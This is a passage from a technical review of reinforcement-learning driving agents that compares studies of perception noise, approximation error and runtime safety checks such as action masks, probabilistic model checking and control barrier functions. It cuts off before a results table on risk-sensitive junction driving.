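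Sisask and colleagues found a similar difference between two networks of almost the same size, each with about 600,000 adjustable weights. Their Deep Sets network keeps only the largest value of each learned feature in each group of objects, while their Transformer compares all objects with one another. Deep Sets is simpler and runs faster, so it trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving, compared with 57 years for the Transformer, but it still collided about twice as often.

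These comparisons are the strongest evidence in this group of studies that function approximation affects safety, because the perception data were exact and agents with better networks had far fewer collisions. But the comparisons do not show that errors in Q-values caused the crashes, because a design change can affect SAC's policy network as well as its critic. A weaker design may also learn more slowly and improve with longer training.

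Network size alone seems to matter less. Sisask and colleagues tried larger networks in preliminary experiments and found little difference in capability. GigaFlow gets better results with about ten times as many weights, but it was also trained on different maps, including synthetic ones made for CARLA, so it is unclear how much the extra weights contributed.

The choice of training traffic can matter as much as the choice of network. Charraut and colleagues trained one agent on the Waymo recordings, another on the nuPlan driving recordings, and a third on both. In tests on Waymo recordings, the first collided in 1.76% of runs, the second in 7.30%, and the third in 2.49%. All three agents received exact scene data, but the nuPlan agent encountered situations unlike those in its training.

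Transfer in the opposite direction caused a different kind of failure. On nuPlan recordings, the agent trained on Waymo data left the road more often than the one trained on nuPlan, although it collided slightly less often (1.89% against 2.27%). The effect of the unfamiliar roads would not have been visible from the collision rate alone.

### Isolating approximation error

To attribute a collision to approximation error, researchers would have to rule out each of the other causes. One way is to examine every collision in the following steps:

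1. Give the agent exact inputs, switch off exploration and random sampling of actions, and record each run.
2. After a collision, return the simulator to a point several seconds before the impact and search for a sequence of actions that avoids it. If none exists, go back further. A run that begins with the cars overlapping drops out at this step.
3. Add up the rewards of the original and the collision-free sequences. If the reward favors the crash, the reward is at fault.
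4. From the last moment at which the crash was avoidable, try every action many times with different behavior by other drivers, followed each time by the best available driving. The average discounted reward estimates each action's true Q-value.
5. Compare these values with the network's estimates. Approximation error caused the unsafe choice if the network ranked the chosen action highest but another action had a higher true value.

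Xie and Liu carried out part of this procedure at the simulated junction, where their slow search ruled out unavoidable crashes and a badly chosen reward as explanations.

The fourth step is necessary because a search in replayed traffic can use information about later events that the agent did not have. Suppose a recorded car ahead brakes sharply in the fifth second. The search can find a safe solution in which the agent brakes in the fourth second, before it had any reason to do so. Although the crash was avoidable, continuing at the same speed may have been the best choice given what the agent could know.

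The procedure works differently for PPO agents such as PlanRL and the Tartu agents, because they have no Q-values to compare. Researchers can still find out whether another action had a higher true value, but they would need further tests to tell whether the cause was the policy network, the critic that guided its training, or training that ended too early. They could test the last possibility by training the same network for longer and examining the same scenes again.

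### Adding noise to a parking agent's input

Wei and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) to the position and heading reported to their trained parking agent for every other moving car. They had trained the agent only on exact data and did not retrain it. The agent learns through self-play with PPO, but it is not a pure reinforcement learning policy, because a path planned in advance also influences its actions while the car maneuvers into its space.

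| Standard deviation of the noise | Collisions with moving cars | Collisions with static objects | Successful parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 1.7% | 84.7% |
| 0.10 m and 2° | 2.7% | 1.7% | 83.5% |
| 0.25 m and 5° | 3.5% | 1.8% | 81.2% |
| 0.50 m and 10° | 5.6% | 2.2% | 75.6% |

Total collisions rose from 4.1% to 7.8%. The network and the test were the same in every row, so the change in the input caused the increase. Collisions with static objects serve as a comparison, because the map of those objects stayed exact. They rose by only 0.5 percentage points, while collisions with moving cars rose by 3.2 points.

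Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agent combines its plan with its learned reactions. When another car approaches, the agent relies less on the planned acceleration, so it can brake, wait or reverse. It still relies heavily on the planned steering, which comes from the static map. Noise in the positions of other cars therefore mainly affects the decision to yield.

The rate of collisions with moving cars rises more than proportionally with perception noise. Noise of 0.10 m adds 0.3 percentage points to the rate, which is less than the variation between training runs. Noise of 0.50 m, five times as large, adds more than ten times as much. The threshold calculation in the previous section predicts this pattern.

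In this test, however, even the largest noise raised total collisions to only 7.8%, compared with 8.7% for the most aggressive reward setting. Both results depend on parking conditions, where speeds are low and half a meter is more than a third of a simulated car's width.

### Adding noise to simulated lidar

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, added noise to lidar-like inputs in replayed Waymo traffic and tested each noise level in 500 recorded scenes. Their agents receive 120 distance readings for obstacles and 12 for the edge of the road, all within 50 m. The readings are scaled to between 0 and 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 corresponds to 0.5 m.

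All the agents in this study are reinforcement learning policies trained to maximize reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, called cost, below a limit. An agent trained by one such method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), had an average cost of about 2 per run when its inputs were exact. Even relatively low levels of noise raised its cost above 10.

The simulator adds 2 points to the cost for every step in which the car hits something and 2 for every step in which it is off the road, so a fivefold increase in cost does not mean five times as many collisions. An average cost above 10 corresponds to more than five of these penalties per run, and a few cars that stay off the road for a long time could account for many of them. The CPO agent already left the road in 16% of runs with exact inputs, so road departures may be a large part of the increase.

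Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested a version of CPO with an additional network that predicts how many steps remain before the next collision or road departure. The policy receives this prediction along with the sensor readings. This version's cost stayed below 3 at every noise level they tested, so the harm from noise depends a good deal on the policy.

They suggest that the predictions keep the agent's actions steadier when the readings fluctuate. In a sample of 100 observations, the additional network reduced the variance of the actions by 79.7 percentage points at a noise level of 0.1, but by only 3.5 points at 0.01. Steadier actions are therefore a less convincing explanation for the agent's resistance to noise when the noise is low. The modified agent is also more cautious with exact inputs. Its cost is lower, but it reaches its destination in 82% of runs instead of 88%. Some of its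 resistance to noise may come from this caution.

### Noise in dense highway traffic

*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates for Plan-R1, a reinforcement learning policy used as a baseline for the paper's own system, also called REINS. That system selects maneuvers with driving rules written by a large language model, not with a reinforcement learning policy, and uses a learned model of traffic to predict the outcome before it acts. Both systems choose among changing lanes to the left or right, speeding up, slowing down and doing nothing.

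In 20-second episodes on a crowded simulated highway, Plan-R1 collided 12.83% of the time with exact inputs, and REINS 5.67%. In tests that added observation noise of 2.5% to 10% and dropped 5% of frames, the collision rate rose to 19.87% for Plan-R1 and to at most 8.14% for REINS. Plan-R1's increase was much larger in percentage points (7.04 versus at most 2.47), but the relative increases were closer (55% versus at most 44%).

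The increase for Plan-R1 is too large to be due to chance if the noise tests had about as many episodes as the main tests. Cui and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per scenario in the main tests, and with that many, a rate of this size typically varies by about one percentage point by chance. The result does not separate the effect of noisy values from that of lost frames.

The collision rate was high even without noise, perhaps partly because Cui and colleagues deliberately made the traffic difficult. Two conventional planners that do not learn Q-values collided in 14.27% and 16.76% of the same highway episodes, so some crashes may have been hard for any of these systems to avoid. At simulated intersections with exact inputs, Plan-R1 collided in 20.37% of episodes, slightly more often than on the highway with noise.

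### Missed objects and errors that last

Gaussian noise is a poor model of perception missing an object completely. Suppose the readings in the lidar experiment place a car 20 m away. For the car to vanish, every reading that hits it would have to rise to the 50 m maximum. That is an error of 30 m, or 60 standard deviations when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Real perception software can lose the whole car in a single step, for example when glare prevents detection.

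Noise in the lidar readings is also easier to average out than an error in a car's position. If four readings, each with 0.5 m of noise, come from the same car and their errors are independent, their average has 0.25 m of noise. A tracking error of 0.5 m shifts the whole car's perceived position, and the agent has no other readings to correct it with. The lidar and parking experiments therefore present different problems even where the stated noise is the same size.

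Dropping frames is closer to a detection failure, but the length of the failure matters. The highway simulator uses five frames per second. If each frame is dropped independently with a probability of 5%, a 20-second episode has only about a 1% chance of losing three frames in a row, or 0.6 seconds of data. In the running example, the missed detection that made a collision inevitable lasted two seconds, or ten frames at this rate.

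Missing information is also harmless if the agent never learned to use it. Sisask and colleagues placed two cars on a collision course at junctions where one faced a stop line, then removed the line from the agents' input. In 62 of 63 scenes, the same car yielded with and without the line. The training reward did not penalize crossing stop lines, and the agents apparently based their decisions on the other car.

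*V-Max* includes options for adding noise and hiding objects, but its benchmark rates come from exact perception. In its "noisy initialization" test, the simulator disturbs the car's own movement during the first second, then gives the agent an accurate description of the result. The SAC agent's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% (about nine collisions in 294 runs). The test measures how well the agent recovers from an unusual starting position and, despite its name, contains no perception error.

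### Comparing rates from different simulators

The studies count collisions per run, per kilometer, per parking attempt or per 20-second episode. Converting the units does not make the results comparable, because the test conditions also differ. For example, at an assumed speed of 10 m/s, the best *V-Max* agent's collision rate of 1.74% per run is equivalent to about 0.22 collisions per kilometer, compared with 0.31 for PlanRL. The *V-Max* figure is affected by errors in recorded data and by cars that cannot react, while PlanRL's comes from longer routes through simulated towns.

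The behavior of other drivers alone can change the collision rate. With exact perception, the parking agent collided in 4.1% of attempts when the other cars braked for it, 6.0% when they repeated recorded movements, and 3.6% when copies of the agent drove them. The 1.9-percentage-point difference between braking and replayed cars is larger than the increase caused by 0.25 m of perception noise.

The same training method can also produce very different collision rates in different tasks. Wei and colleagues trained a parking agent with their own version of GigaFlow's method, and it collided in 3.8% of attempts when the other cars were reactive, compared with 0.43% for the original GigaFlow in the Waymo test. Parking requires tighter maneuvers, and the parking agent was trained with much less computing power, so its higher rate does not mean that its perception or value estimates were worse.

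## Runtime checks that assume accurate perception: designs, guarantees and tests

The emergency-braking rule in the previous section more than halved one agent's collisions with other vehicles but did not eliminate them. Emergency braking works only if enough room remains, so a check also has to reject actions that use up that room. The designs in this section calculate which actions to reject, and all of them assume that the reported positions and speeds of other road users are correct.

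### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

In the running example, where the cars start 40 m apart, the second acceleration makes a crash inevitable. One second later the cars are still 18 m apart, and a second after that they are 4 m apart, so a check that looked only one or two seconds ahead would allow the action.

The check therefore has to make sure that the car still has a way out after each action. It can do this by keeping a fallback plan, which is a sequence of actions that avoids a collision under the stated assumptions about other traffic. An induction shows that this is enough:

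1. At the start, the car has a fallback plan that the check has verified.
2. At each decision, the check works out where the agent's proposed action would leave the car, then looks for a fallback plan from there. If it finds one, the car carries out the action and keeps the new plan. Otherwise the car carries out the first action of the old plan, and the rest of that plan remains valid.
3. In both cases the car completes the step without a collision and has a verified plan for the next decision. It therefore never collides.

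This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses actions, so it holds even for a badly trained agent. It does require that other drivers stay within the assumptions and that the car responds to commands as calculated. The plan must also end in a state where the car can remain safely, such as following another car at a sufficient distance.

In the running example, the best fallback plan is to keep braking hard. After the first acceleration, the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is 12 m/s. Hard braking would use 12 + 8 + 4 = 24 m, so the check allows that acceleration. After a second acceleration, the gap would be 18 m and hard braking from 14 m/s would use 14 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 32 m, so the check rejects this action and the car brakes hard. If the car ahead might itself brake at 4 m/s², the agent's car has no valid plan even at a gap of 40 m. The induction then fails at its first step, so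 the check provides no guarantee.

With more road users, finding a plan requires a large search. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the number of combinations of actions grows exponentially with the time horizon. Two cars with four actions each can produce about a trillion sequences over ten steps. The four designs below differ mainly in how they avoid this search.

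### Masking by predicted trajectories

Isele and colleagues, at Honda's research institute, assume that each road user performs a single maneuver over the whole horizon. Their agent, a deep Q-network, turns left at a junction without signals. It can wait or enter at one of three accelerations.

The check predicts that every other vehicle will keep its present speed. It surrounds each predicted position with a margin that starts at 2 m and widens with time, to allow for some braking and acceleration. For each of the agent's three possible accelerations, it then simulates the agent's car along its intended path until the turn is complete. If the car's region overlaps another vehicle's at any moment, the check masks that acceleration so the agent cannot select it. If all three accelerations fail, the car falls back to waiting.

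The guarantee is probabilistic. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity lies more than k standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k², whatever its distribution. Isele and colleagues halve this limit because only deviations toward the agent's car matter, which is valid if deviations in both directions are equally likely. In their example, the margin is 15 m and they assume the other driver moves up to 8 m away from a collision. Random deviations with a standard deviation of 3 m would then have to exceed 23 m, or about 7.7 standard deviations. The halved limit on this probability is about 0.85% per vehicle, and the limits for several vehicles add up.

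This is a weak guarantee for a car that crosses many junctions. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 71 standard deviations, or 212 m. The mask did far better in simulation, where an agent trained on 20,000 turns without a collision. But the simulated drivers followed a standard model that brakes for other cars, which fits the assumption that drivers protect themselves. Isele and colleagues say that their method ignores many situations an adversarial driver could create.

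### A threshold on the probability of staying safe

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, calculate a probability of success for every action before training begins. They use model checking, a family of methods that test whether a mathematical model of a system meets a formal requirement. Here the requirement is to complete a left turn without a collision. The algorithm sets the probability P to 1 in states where the turn is complete and 0 after a collision, then repeatedly updates all other states:

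P(s, a) = Σ (probability of moving from s to s′ after action a) × (highest P available in s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This resembles Q-learning with a reward of 1 for a completed turn and no discounting. The difference is that the algorithm uses a known model of traffic and a table, so no neural network approximates the result.

The agent may choose any action whose P exceeds a threshold of 0.9999. If no action qualifies, the car takes the one with the highest P. In the earlier example, accelerating has a 1% chance of causing a crash, so its P is 0.99 and the check rejects it, however much the reward favors speed.

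The table requires a grid, with positions 2 m apart and vehicle speeds 2 m/s apart. The agent's car has 204 possible states on this grid, the other car 793 and a pedestrian 145, which makes about 23 million combinations. Bouton and colleagues avoided the full calculation by treating the other car and the pedestrian separately and allowing only actions that passed both checks. They tested the resulting policies in 10,000 simulations.

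| Policy, with one car and one pedestrian | Collisions | Average time steps to complete the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no check | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the check | 0 | 28.5 |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0 | 87.3 |

The agent contributes speed, but the safety comes from the check, as the induction predicts. Even random choices caused no collisions, as the last row shows.

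Ten thousand runs without a collision are too few to confirm a guarantee of 0.9999. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, there would still be a 37% chance of no collisions in that many runs. At 95% confidence, the result shows only that the risk is below about 3 in 10,000, and confirming the guarantee would take about 30,000 collision-free runs. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that collisions might occur with more simulations. The simulated road users also followed the same model as the check, so the test could not reveal an error in that model.

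Another weakness is that the threshold limits the risk of each decision but not of the whole turn. P assumes that the car takes the safest available action from the next step on, but the agent may instead take another action that only just meets the threshold. An agent that accepted a risk of almost 1 in 10,000 at each of 28 decisions would have a total risk of about 0.28%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a risk budget for the whole run. If the budget is 0.01% and an action has a 0.004% risk of an immediate crash, about 0.006% remains for later decisions. The check permits a choice only if the expected budget afterwards, counting a violation as 100%, is no larger than the current budget.

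Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also drop the assumption that the traffic model is known. If the car ahead did not brake in any of 300 recorded cases, the simplest estimate of its braking probability is zero, but a true probability of 1% would produce such a record about 5% of the time. Their check learns a range for each probability and plans for the worst values within it. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence. They show that checks built on single estimates can break their safety limit, and they prove that, for the learned ranges, their own check permits every safe policy and no unsafe one.

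### Every position that another car could reach

Both earlier designs depend on how likely other drivers are to take particular actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff remove that dependence by calculating every position another vehicle could occupy, given its physical limits and rules such as the ban on reversing on a highway.

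For each maneuver the agent could choose, a planner generates possible paths up to 2.7 seconds long and appends full braking to each one. For every time interval, the check compares the space the car would occupy with the space other vehicles could occupy. The maneuver passes if the two never overlap and the car ends in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely. The appended braking serves only to prove that a way out exists, as the induction requires, and the car never carries it out. If no maneuver passes, a separately verified cruise control keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance.

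The agent uses PPO, and the mask sets the probability of every rejected maneuver to exactly zero, so random sampling cannot select one.

The guarantee is that the agent will not cause a collision, provided that the physical limits are right. Krasowski and colleagues assume that vehicles can brake at up to 11.5 m/s² and that reaction takes 0.32 seconds. Their safe distance is

(v² − u²) / (2 × 11.5 m/s²) + v × 0.32 s,

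where v is the speed of the following car and u that of the leader. For a car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, this comes to about 31 m. If the road surface allowed both cars to brake at only 6 m/s², the same formula would require 51 m. A check that used the first figure on that road would permit maneuvers that could end in a crash.

They tested the method on 5.1 hours of traffic recorded on German highways. In each scene, which lasted about 12.5 seconds, the agent replaced one recorded car and had to reach that car's final position. They trained both standard networks and networks with memory.

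| Agent | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no check | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Network with memory, no check | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Standard network with the check | 0 | 75.4% |
| Network with memory and the check | 0 | 87.5% |

The test excludes collisions that the agent did not cause, such as a recorded car hitting it from behind. This matches the guarantee, but a passenger could still experience a crash even if the test result is zero.

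### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the search for a plan with a single number, h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a system that acts in steps, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition

h(next state) ≥ ρ × h(current state),

with ρ between 0 and 1. If h is 20 now and ρ is 0.8, h must be at least 16 after one step and 12.8 after two. It can approach zero but never become negative. This is the same induction in another form, and it holds if every safe state offers at least one action that meets the condition. The check, often called a safety filter, leaves an acceptable action alone and otherwise replaces it with the nearest one that meets the condition.

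In Nageshrao and colleagues' 2022 version for highway driving, the function for a car ahead is

h = gap − 1 s × own speed − 6 m.

Their condition limits how fast h may fall: its rate of change plus l × h must not be negative, where l sets how early the check reacts. The gap shrinks at the closing speed, and acceleration raises the car's own speed, so the condition becomes

acceleration ≤ (l × h − closing speed) / 1 s.

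Suppose the agent's car travels at 30 m/s and is closing at 10 m/s, and l is 0.5 per second, close to Ford's values at these distances.

| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 24 m | 2 m/s² |
| 56 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 14 m | −3 m/s² |
| 40 m | 4 m | −8 m/s² |

The check restricts the agent gradually as the gap shrinks, whereas Ford's rule-based check could only choose among three fixed responses. It also requires a minimum gap when two cars travel at the same speed, a case the old rule ignored. At 30 m/s, this gap is 36 m.

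In the last row, the condition requires braking at 8 m/s², twice the agent's hard braking in the running example. If the car cannot brake that hard, the check applies the strongest braking available, and the guarantee no longer holds. The formula does not state an assumption about whether the driver ahead will brake, but the guarantee depends on one, because sudden braking ahead raises the closing speed and therefore the deceleration the agent's car needs.

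Ford's check can also steer. It compares the distance needed to brake with the distance needed to steer around an obstacle, and selects braking, steering or both. Braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed, while steering distance grows only in proportion to it. With Ford's sideways clearance of 3.15 m, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² needs 6 m to brake and 13 m to steer at a closing speed of 10 m/s. At 30 m/s, it needs 56 m to brake and 38 m to steer.

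Requirements for different cars can conflict, for example when the car must steer left to satisfy one and right to satisfy another. The check then replaces sideways requirements with braking requirements, one at a time, until it finds a solution. If braking for the car ahead conflicts with keeping clear of a car behind, it drops the requirement for the car behind. If no steering solution exists, it brakes fully. It can also let the car leave the road briefly. These steps are sensible, but when the check drops a requirement, the corresponding guarantee no longer holds.

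Another gap arises because Ford's condition describes continuous motion, whereas the check recalculates ten times a second. Yang and colleagues analyze this gap for a simple system that controls its velocity directly. If each step can reduce h by up to μ more than the condition allows, the accumulated errors can take h at most μ / (1 − ρ) below zero. This limit shrinks as updates become more frequent, and Yang and colleagues consider steps of up to 0.01 seconds small enough in typical simulations.

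### Why collisions remain with a check

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a check called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS) on merging, highway driving, junctions and a racetrack. It starts with a budget for the total safety cost of a run, where cost measures how close the car comes to other vehicles or the edge of the road. At each step it divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left:

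threshold = (budget − cost so far) / steps left.

With a cost budget of 2 for 40 steps, the threshold starts at 0.05. If the car has used 1.5 of the budget after 20 steps, the threshold drops to 0.025. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers it further. When a proposed action's cost exceeds the threshold, the check replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted cost.

The same deep Q-network drove with and without the check, in traffic ranging from steady to highly variable. With the check, the average collision rate fell about 92%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. It fell from 0.0855 to 0.0051 on the highway and from 0.1119 to 0.0120 in merging.

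The size of the improvement is uncertain because the detailed results contain apparent errors. In merging, two of the unchecked agent's collision rates, 0.1231 and 0.1992, have the same digits as its minimum distances in the same tests, 12.31 and 19.92. The same standard deviations are also reported for collision rate, closeness to other vehicles and minimum distance, which are different quantities, so at least one of these sets of figures is probably wrong.

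CPSS does not maintain a verified fallback plan, so it is unsurprising that some collisions remain. Tomashevskiy proves that every executed action has a cost no higher than the threshold, but assumes that such an action always exists. When a car is boxed in by traffic, even the least risky action may exceed the threshold. The cost also only approximates danger. An action can keep the car at an acceptable distance now but leave it moving too fast to stop two seconds later, as the second acceleration does in the running example.

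The safe-distance mask by Yan and colleagues has a similar gap. It tests the distances to the cars in front and behind in both lanes. If all four are too short, it rejects accelerating, slowing down and changing lanes, and leaves only "idle", which maintains the current speed. But idling has not been shown to be safe in this situation. A car too close to its leader may need to brake even if another car is close behind.

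A collision can also happen because another driver violates the check's assumptions about how others drive. Assumptions that cover more kinds of behavior prevent more of these crashes but make the check reject more actions that would have been harmless.

### Slower driving and needless interventions

Set-based prediction reserves all the road that another car could occupy, which can be far more than the car will use. A car traveling at 30 m/s will cover 81 m in 2.7 seconds if it holds its speed, but only 39 m if it brakes at 11.5 m/s². A check that allows for both must keep 42 m of road clear, even though the car will almost certainly use only one end of it. In dense traffic, such regions can fill most of the road. Krasowski and colleagues found that their agent drove more cautiously than human drivers do in such traffic.

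Their checked agents missed the goal more often, as the table above shows, but drove at almost the same average speed as the recorded drivers. Average speed alone would therefore not have revealed the missed goals. In Bouton and colleagues' test with a car and a pedestrian, the checked agent took 28% longer to turn than the unchecked one. With only a pedestrian, the checked agent was faster, taking 17.2 time steps compared with 22.7.

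A runtime check can let an agent drive faster because the reward no longer needs a collision penalty. When Bouton and colleagues trained an unchecked agent with a collision penalty of −5 and a reward of 1 for completing the turn, it learned to stay where it was. None of the penalties they tried made the unchecked agent as safe as the checked one at a similar speed.

The agent can also learn to choose well among the actions the mask permits. Isele and colleagues rewarded one agent for keeping its distance from other cars. In light traffic it often waited a little longer than the mask required, and in dense traffic it tended to take the first permitted opening. Widening the margin of a rule-based driver gave much worse results. The researchers caution that the mask rejects some actions known to be safe, so the learned policy may not be optimal.

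Tomashevskiy bounds the reward lost to interventions. If the check intervenes in at most a share η of decisions, and each intervention reduces the immediate reward by at most Δ, the total discounted loss is at most η × Δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This assumes that runs with and without the check remain otherwise comparable. For example, if the check intervenes in 5% of decisions, each intervention loses up to 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the bound is 0.25. In real traffic, one intervention can change what happens afterward, so the bound is only a rough guide.

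The check also slowed training in Krasowski and colleagues' study. A training step took 0.112 seconds without the check and 5.46 seconds with it, because the software had to generate and test paths for every maneuver. The checked agents needed only a third as many steps, but their training still took about 16 times as long.

### Keeping or removing the check after training

Krasowski and colleagues also switched the check off after training. The agents that had trained with it then collided in 23% and 27% of test scenes, compared with about 1% for agents trained without it. The check had kept these agents out of dangerous situations, so they had not learned to handle them. As discussed in earlier sections, such dependence on a check is less likely for Ford's agent, which received a penalty for each rejected action.

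Yang and colleagues argue that training can avoid this dependence and make the check unnecessary afterwards. Their main application is a humanoid robot, which has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position. During training, a barrier-function filter corrects the robot's actions, and the reward includes two penalties. One grows with how far the proposed action breaks the safety condition, and the other grows with how much the filter changes that action.

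They compared this with simpler methods in a two-dimensional navigation task with obstacles, using more than 1,000 random test environments.

| Training method | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalties | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalties only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

An agent trained with the filter alone did worse without it than an agent trained with no protection, which agrees with Krasowski and colleagues' result. An agent trained with both the filter and penalties retained most of what the filter had enforced. However, most of this benefit came from the penalties, since adding the filter during training raised success by less than one percentage point. The filter helped more when random disturbances affected the agent's movement, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%. The physical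 robot also avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

Kuutti and colleagues' car-following study also favours training with the check. They tested every agent with the check off. Their larger network kept a minimum headway of 1.69 seconds if it had trained with the check and 1.53 seconds if it had not. They do not consider this difference significant by itself, and the shortest distance was smaller for the agent trained with the check, at 13.4 m compared with 15.3 m. The benefit was much clearer for their small network. When an adversary trained to cause crashes drove the car ahead, the small network trained with the check still avoided collisions, while the one trained without it kept colliding.

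These results show that training with a check can make an agent safer, but the guarantee is lost when the check is turned off. Nothing then verifies that the next action leaves a way out, so the induction no longer applies. The 92.7% success rate without the filter was measured in one set of tests, and it means that failures rose from 1.0% to 7.3% when the filter was removed. Kuutti and colleagues' larger network had no crashes in up to ten hours of ordinary test driving, but at 95% confidence that shows only that it crashes less than about once every three hours.

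Removing the check makes more sense if the machine cannot run it fast enough or if its interventions cause harm. For a car that can run the check, the navigation results favor training with penalties and keeping the check on, the combination with the highest success rate. An agent can also benefit from the check without training with it. When Krasowski and colleagues added their check to agents trained without one, those agents caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenes, about as often as the better of the two agents trained with it.

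## Runtime checks that allow for perception error

The checks in the previous section treat the reported positions and speeds as correct. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, finds that traditional safety monitors often do the same. Such a check cannot recognize an action that is unsafe only because the real positions or speeds differ from the reported ones.

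### The agent and the check can fail together

Suppose perception in the running example always reports the closing speed 2 m/s too low. The cars start 40 m apart, closing at 10 m/s, and the agent proposes to accelerate. The rule that Nageshrao and colleagues used at Ford subtracts three seconds of closing speed from the gap and requires the result to be more than 15 m. With accurate readings the result was 40 − 3 × 10 = 10 m, so the check rejected the acceleration and prevented a crash. With the biased reading the result is 40 − 3 × 8 = 16 m, so the check allows the acceleration.

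| Time | True gap | True closing speed | Reported closing speed | Reported time to collision | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 10 m/s | 8 m/s | 5 s | Accelerate |
| 1 s | 30 m | 12 m/s | 10 m/s | 3 s | Brake |
| 2 s | 18 m | 10 m/s | 8 m/s | 2.25 s | Brake |
| 3 s | 8 m | 8 m/s | 6 m/s | 1.3 s | Brake hard |
| 4 s | 0 m | 4 m/s | | | Collision |

The bias does harm twice. It lets the acceleration through, and it then keeps the fallback too gentle. At two seconds the true time to collision is 1.8 s, which calls for hard braking, but the check calculates 2.25 s and brakes at 2 m/s². (Ford's fallback is too weak after the acceleration even with accurate readings, but the gap would then close at 2 m/s in the last second instead of 8 m/s.)

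The rule allows the acceleration if perception underestimates the closing speed by more than 1.7 m/s or overestimates the gap by more than 5 m. If perception misses the car ahead, the rule has no gap to test and allows any acceleration.

Multiplying the agent's failure rate by the check's gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. Suppose perception is badly wrong in 1 of 1,000 scenes. The agent chooses unsafely in half of those scenes and in 1 of 10,000 of the others, and the check fails at the same rates, independently of the agent within each group. Each then fails in about 6 of 10,000 scenes overall. Multiplying these overall rates gives a joint failure in about 1 of 2.8 million scenes, but the two actually fail together in about 1 of 4,000, roughly 700 times as often. The correct calculation multiplies the agent's failure rate by the check's failure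 rate in scenes where the agent has already failed, which here is about 42%.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe the problem with a graph in which each arrow leads from one function to another that depends on it, and a fault passes along the arrow with some probability. Suppose an image-processing stage feeds an object detector, and a separate check guards against detector faults. If the check is reliable and uses nothing from the image-processing stage, faults in the stage or the detector cannot reach the planner. If the check also uses the stage's output, a fault there can disable the check while the detector is wrong. With an 80% chance that a detector fault affects the plan and a 50% chance that the stage's fault affects the check, the combined failure gets through 40% of the time. Bansal and colleagues prove that such a link breaks the guarantee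 whenever both probabilities are above zero. Ford's object list is such a link, because the agent and the check both depend on it.

### Margins for measurement error

Kamran and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, built a check that assumes the readings are wrong. Their agent crosses or merges at junctions where obstacles hide part of the traffic. Every 0.3 seconds it raises, lowers or keeps its acceleration, and the check tests the proposal in four steps:

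1. For the nearest reported car in each crossing lane, the check shifts the distance and speed by three standard deviations in the dangerous direction, then assumes that the car accelerates to the maximum speed.
2. It shifts the readings for the car ahead in the same way and assumes that this car brakes to a standstill.
3. Where an obstacle blocks the view, it assumes that a hidden car is approaching at the maximum speed from the nearest point it cannot observe.
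4. It simulates the proposed action until the next decision. The action passes if the agent's car could then still stop more than 0.5 m before the crossing traffic, or clear the junction with more than 0.5 s to spare.

This check applies the fallback-plan argument from the previous section to the worst scene consistent with the readings. It covers only one decision ahead and the nearest car in each lane, so it needs little computation.

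During training, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 m in distance and 2 m/s in speed, scaled by how far away the other car was. Ignoring the scaling, the margins are 3 m and 6 m/s. In the running example, the biased report of 40 m and 8 m/s would then count as 37 m and 14 m/s. Even if the car ahead held its speed, only hard braking could still avoid a collision, so the check would reject the acceleration. A margin covers a constant bias as well as scatter, as long as the total error stays within it. But the car would also brake hard if the report were correct, even though it could then have accelerated safely.

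Margins this wide can cause frequent interventions, so Kamran and colleagues trained the agent to avoid triggering them. The agent earned 1 point for getting through the junction. If it proposed an action that the check rejected, it lost 1 point and the run ended. A deep Q-network trained with this reward drove very slowly.

Their main agent instead learns the whole distribution of returns for each action. It compares actions by their average return over the worst share α of outcomes, called conditional value at risk. Suppose accelerating earns 1 point 90% of the time and loses 1 point the other 10%, while waiting always earns 0.7. With α at 100%, the agent accelerates, because that averages 0.8. With α at 20%, half of the outcomes counted for accelerating are losses, so its average falls to 0 and the agent waits. During training, α varied at random from run to run, so a single network can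 drive at any level of caution without retraining.

The table shows results for traffic in which 30% of drivers yield. The interference cost is the sum of the squares of all emergency jerks (changes in acceleration per second), divided by the number of runs. One emergency command per run at the limit of 5 m/s³ would give a cost of 25. The rule-based driver always takes the fastest action that the check permits.

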